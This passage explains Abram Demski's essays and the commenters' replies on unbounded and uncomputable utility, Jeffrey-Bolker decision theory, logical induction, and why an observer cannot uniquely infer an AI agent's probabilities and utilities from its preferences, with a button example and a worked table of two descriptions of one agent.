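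It also excludes some simple bounded functions. In Demski's example, an agent gets a utility of 10 if it ever pushes a button and −10 if it never does. We can describe each world as a string of digits, with a 1 for the day when the agent pushes the button. A program can look for the 1, but it will search forever if the agent never pushes the button.

Demski prefers the Jeffrey-Bolker approach, in which the agent evaluates events directly and there need not be any complete worlds. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 25% chance that it will push the button on day 1, 12.5% on day 2 and so on, and a 50% chance that it never will. Its expected utility is 0. If it hasn't pushed the button after one day, the chance that it ever will falls to 1/3, and its expected utility falls to about −3.3. After two days, these figures are 1/5 and −6. The agent can calculate all this without evaluating an endless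 string, and it will want to push the button immediately.

In a review posted under the essay, a reader objects that this works only because the probabilities are so simple. Suppose the agent chooses a program at random and pushes the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. A computer can simulate this day by day, but no program can calculate the chance that the agent ever pushes the button. The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions. Demski replies that he set up a false dichotomy for illustration, and that his claims about events and about computability are separate.

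In Bolker's version of this approach, an unbounded utility function still has to fit the agent's beliefs.

Demski would ultimately rather use logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The agent can update its expectations in any way that doesn't make it too easy to exploit with bets. Instead of a utility function, the agent has a "logically uncertain variable", a quantity that it can define but may not be able to calculate. The original theory works with variables between 0 and 1, so using it without extending it would bound utility again.

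Logical induction also doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour. If the agent benefits from waiting, it might put off pushing the button forever while always believing it will eventually do so. Demski points out that this belief is coherent, but we might strongly object if we had built the system.

### Inferring an AI's goals from its preferences

A designer who studies an AI agent's preferences to find out what it values may not get a unique answer if those preferences satisfy only the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms. Demski's *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex* represents each event as an arrow. The arrow's horizontal part is the event's probability, and its vertical part is that probability times the event's utility. The more steeply the arrow points upwards, the better the event. Rotating all the arrows by the same angle changes both the probabilities and the utilities, but it leaves the events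 in the same order as long as no arrow reaches the vertical.

In Demski's example, an agent can take a left path or a right path, and is equally likely to be in either of two worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the left path leads to a nasty swamp and the right path to a nice village. P and U are the agent's original probabilities and utilities. The table also gives a second description from Bolker's formula, with P′ = P(1 − U/2) and U′ = U/(1 − U/2). This change has an effect similar to a rotation.

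| Path and world | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World | 1/4 | 1 | 1/8 | 2 |
| Right path, Left World | 1/4 | −1 | 3/8 | −2/3 |
| Left path, Right World | 1/4 | −1/2 | 5/16 | −2/5 |
| Right path, Right World | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/16 | 2/3 |

With the first description, going left is worth 1/4 and going right is worth −1/4. With the second, they are worth 2/7 and −2/9, so the agent goes left either way. But with the second description, the agent strangely believes that it has a 29% chance of being in Left World if it goes left and a 67% chance if it goes right.

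One commenter compares such redescriptions to the "risk-neutral" probabilities that financial traders use. Suppose an investor will pay 40 cents for a dollar to be paid only if there is a boom, and 60 cents for a dollar to be paid only if there is a recession. Her prices alone don't reveal whether she thinks the two equally likely but values money more in a recession, or values money equally in both but thinks a recession more likely.

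The same problem can prevent an observer from telling whether an AI's utility is bounded. For example, the penaliser and the bounder have the same preferences, but only the bounder's utility has an upper limit.

Knowing something about the agent's beliefs can help. Another commenter suggests assuming that the agent considers its path independent of which world it is in. With Bolker's formula, this assumption leaves only the original probabilities and determines the utilities except for their zero and unit. But the observer can't tell from the agent's preferences whether it considers the two independent, and would have to find out some other way.
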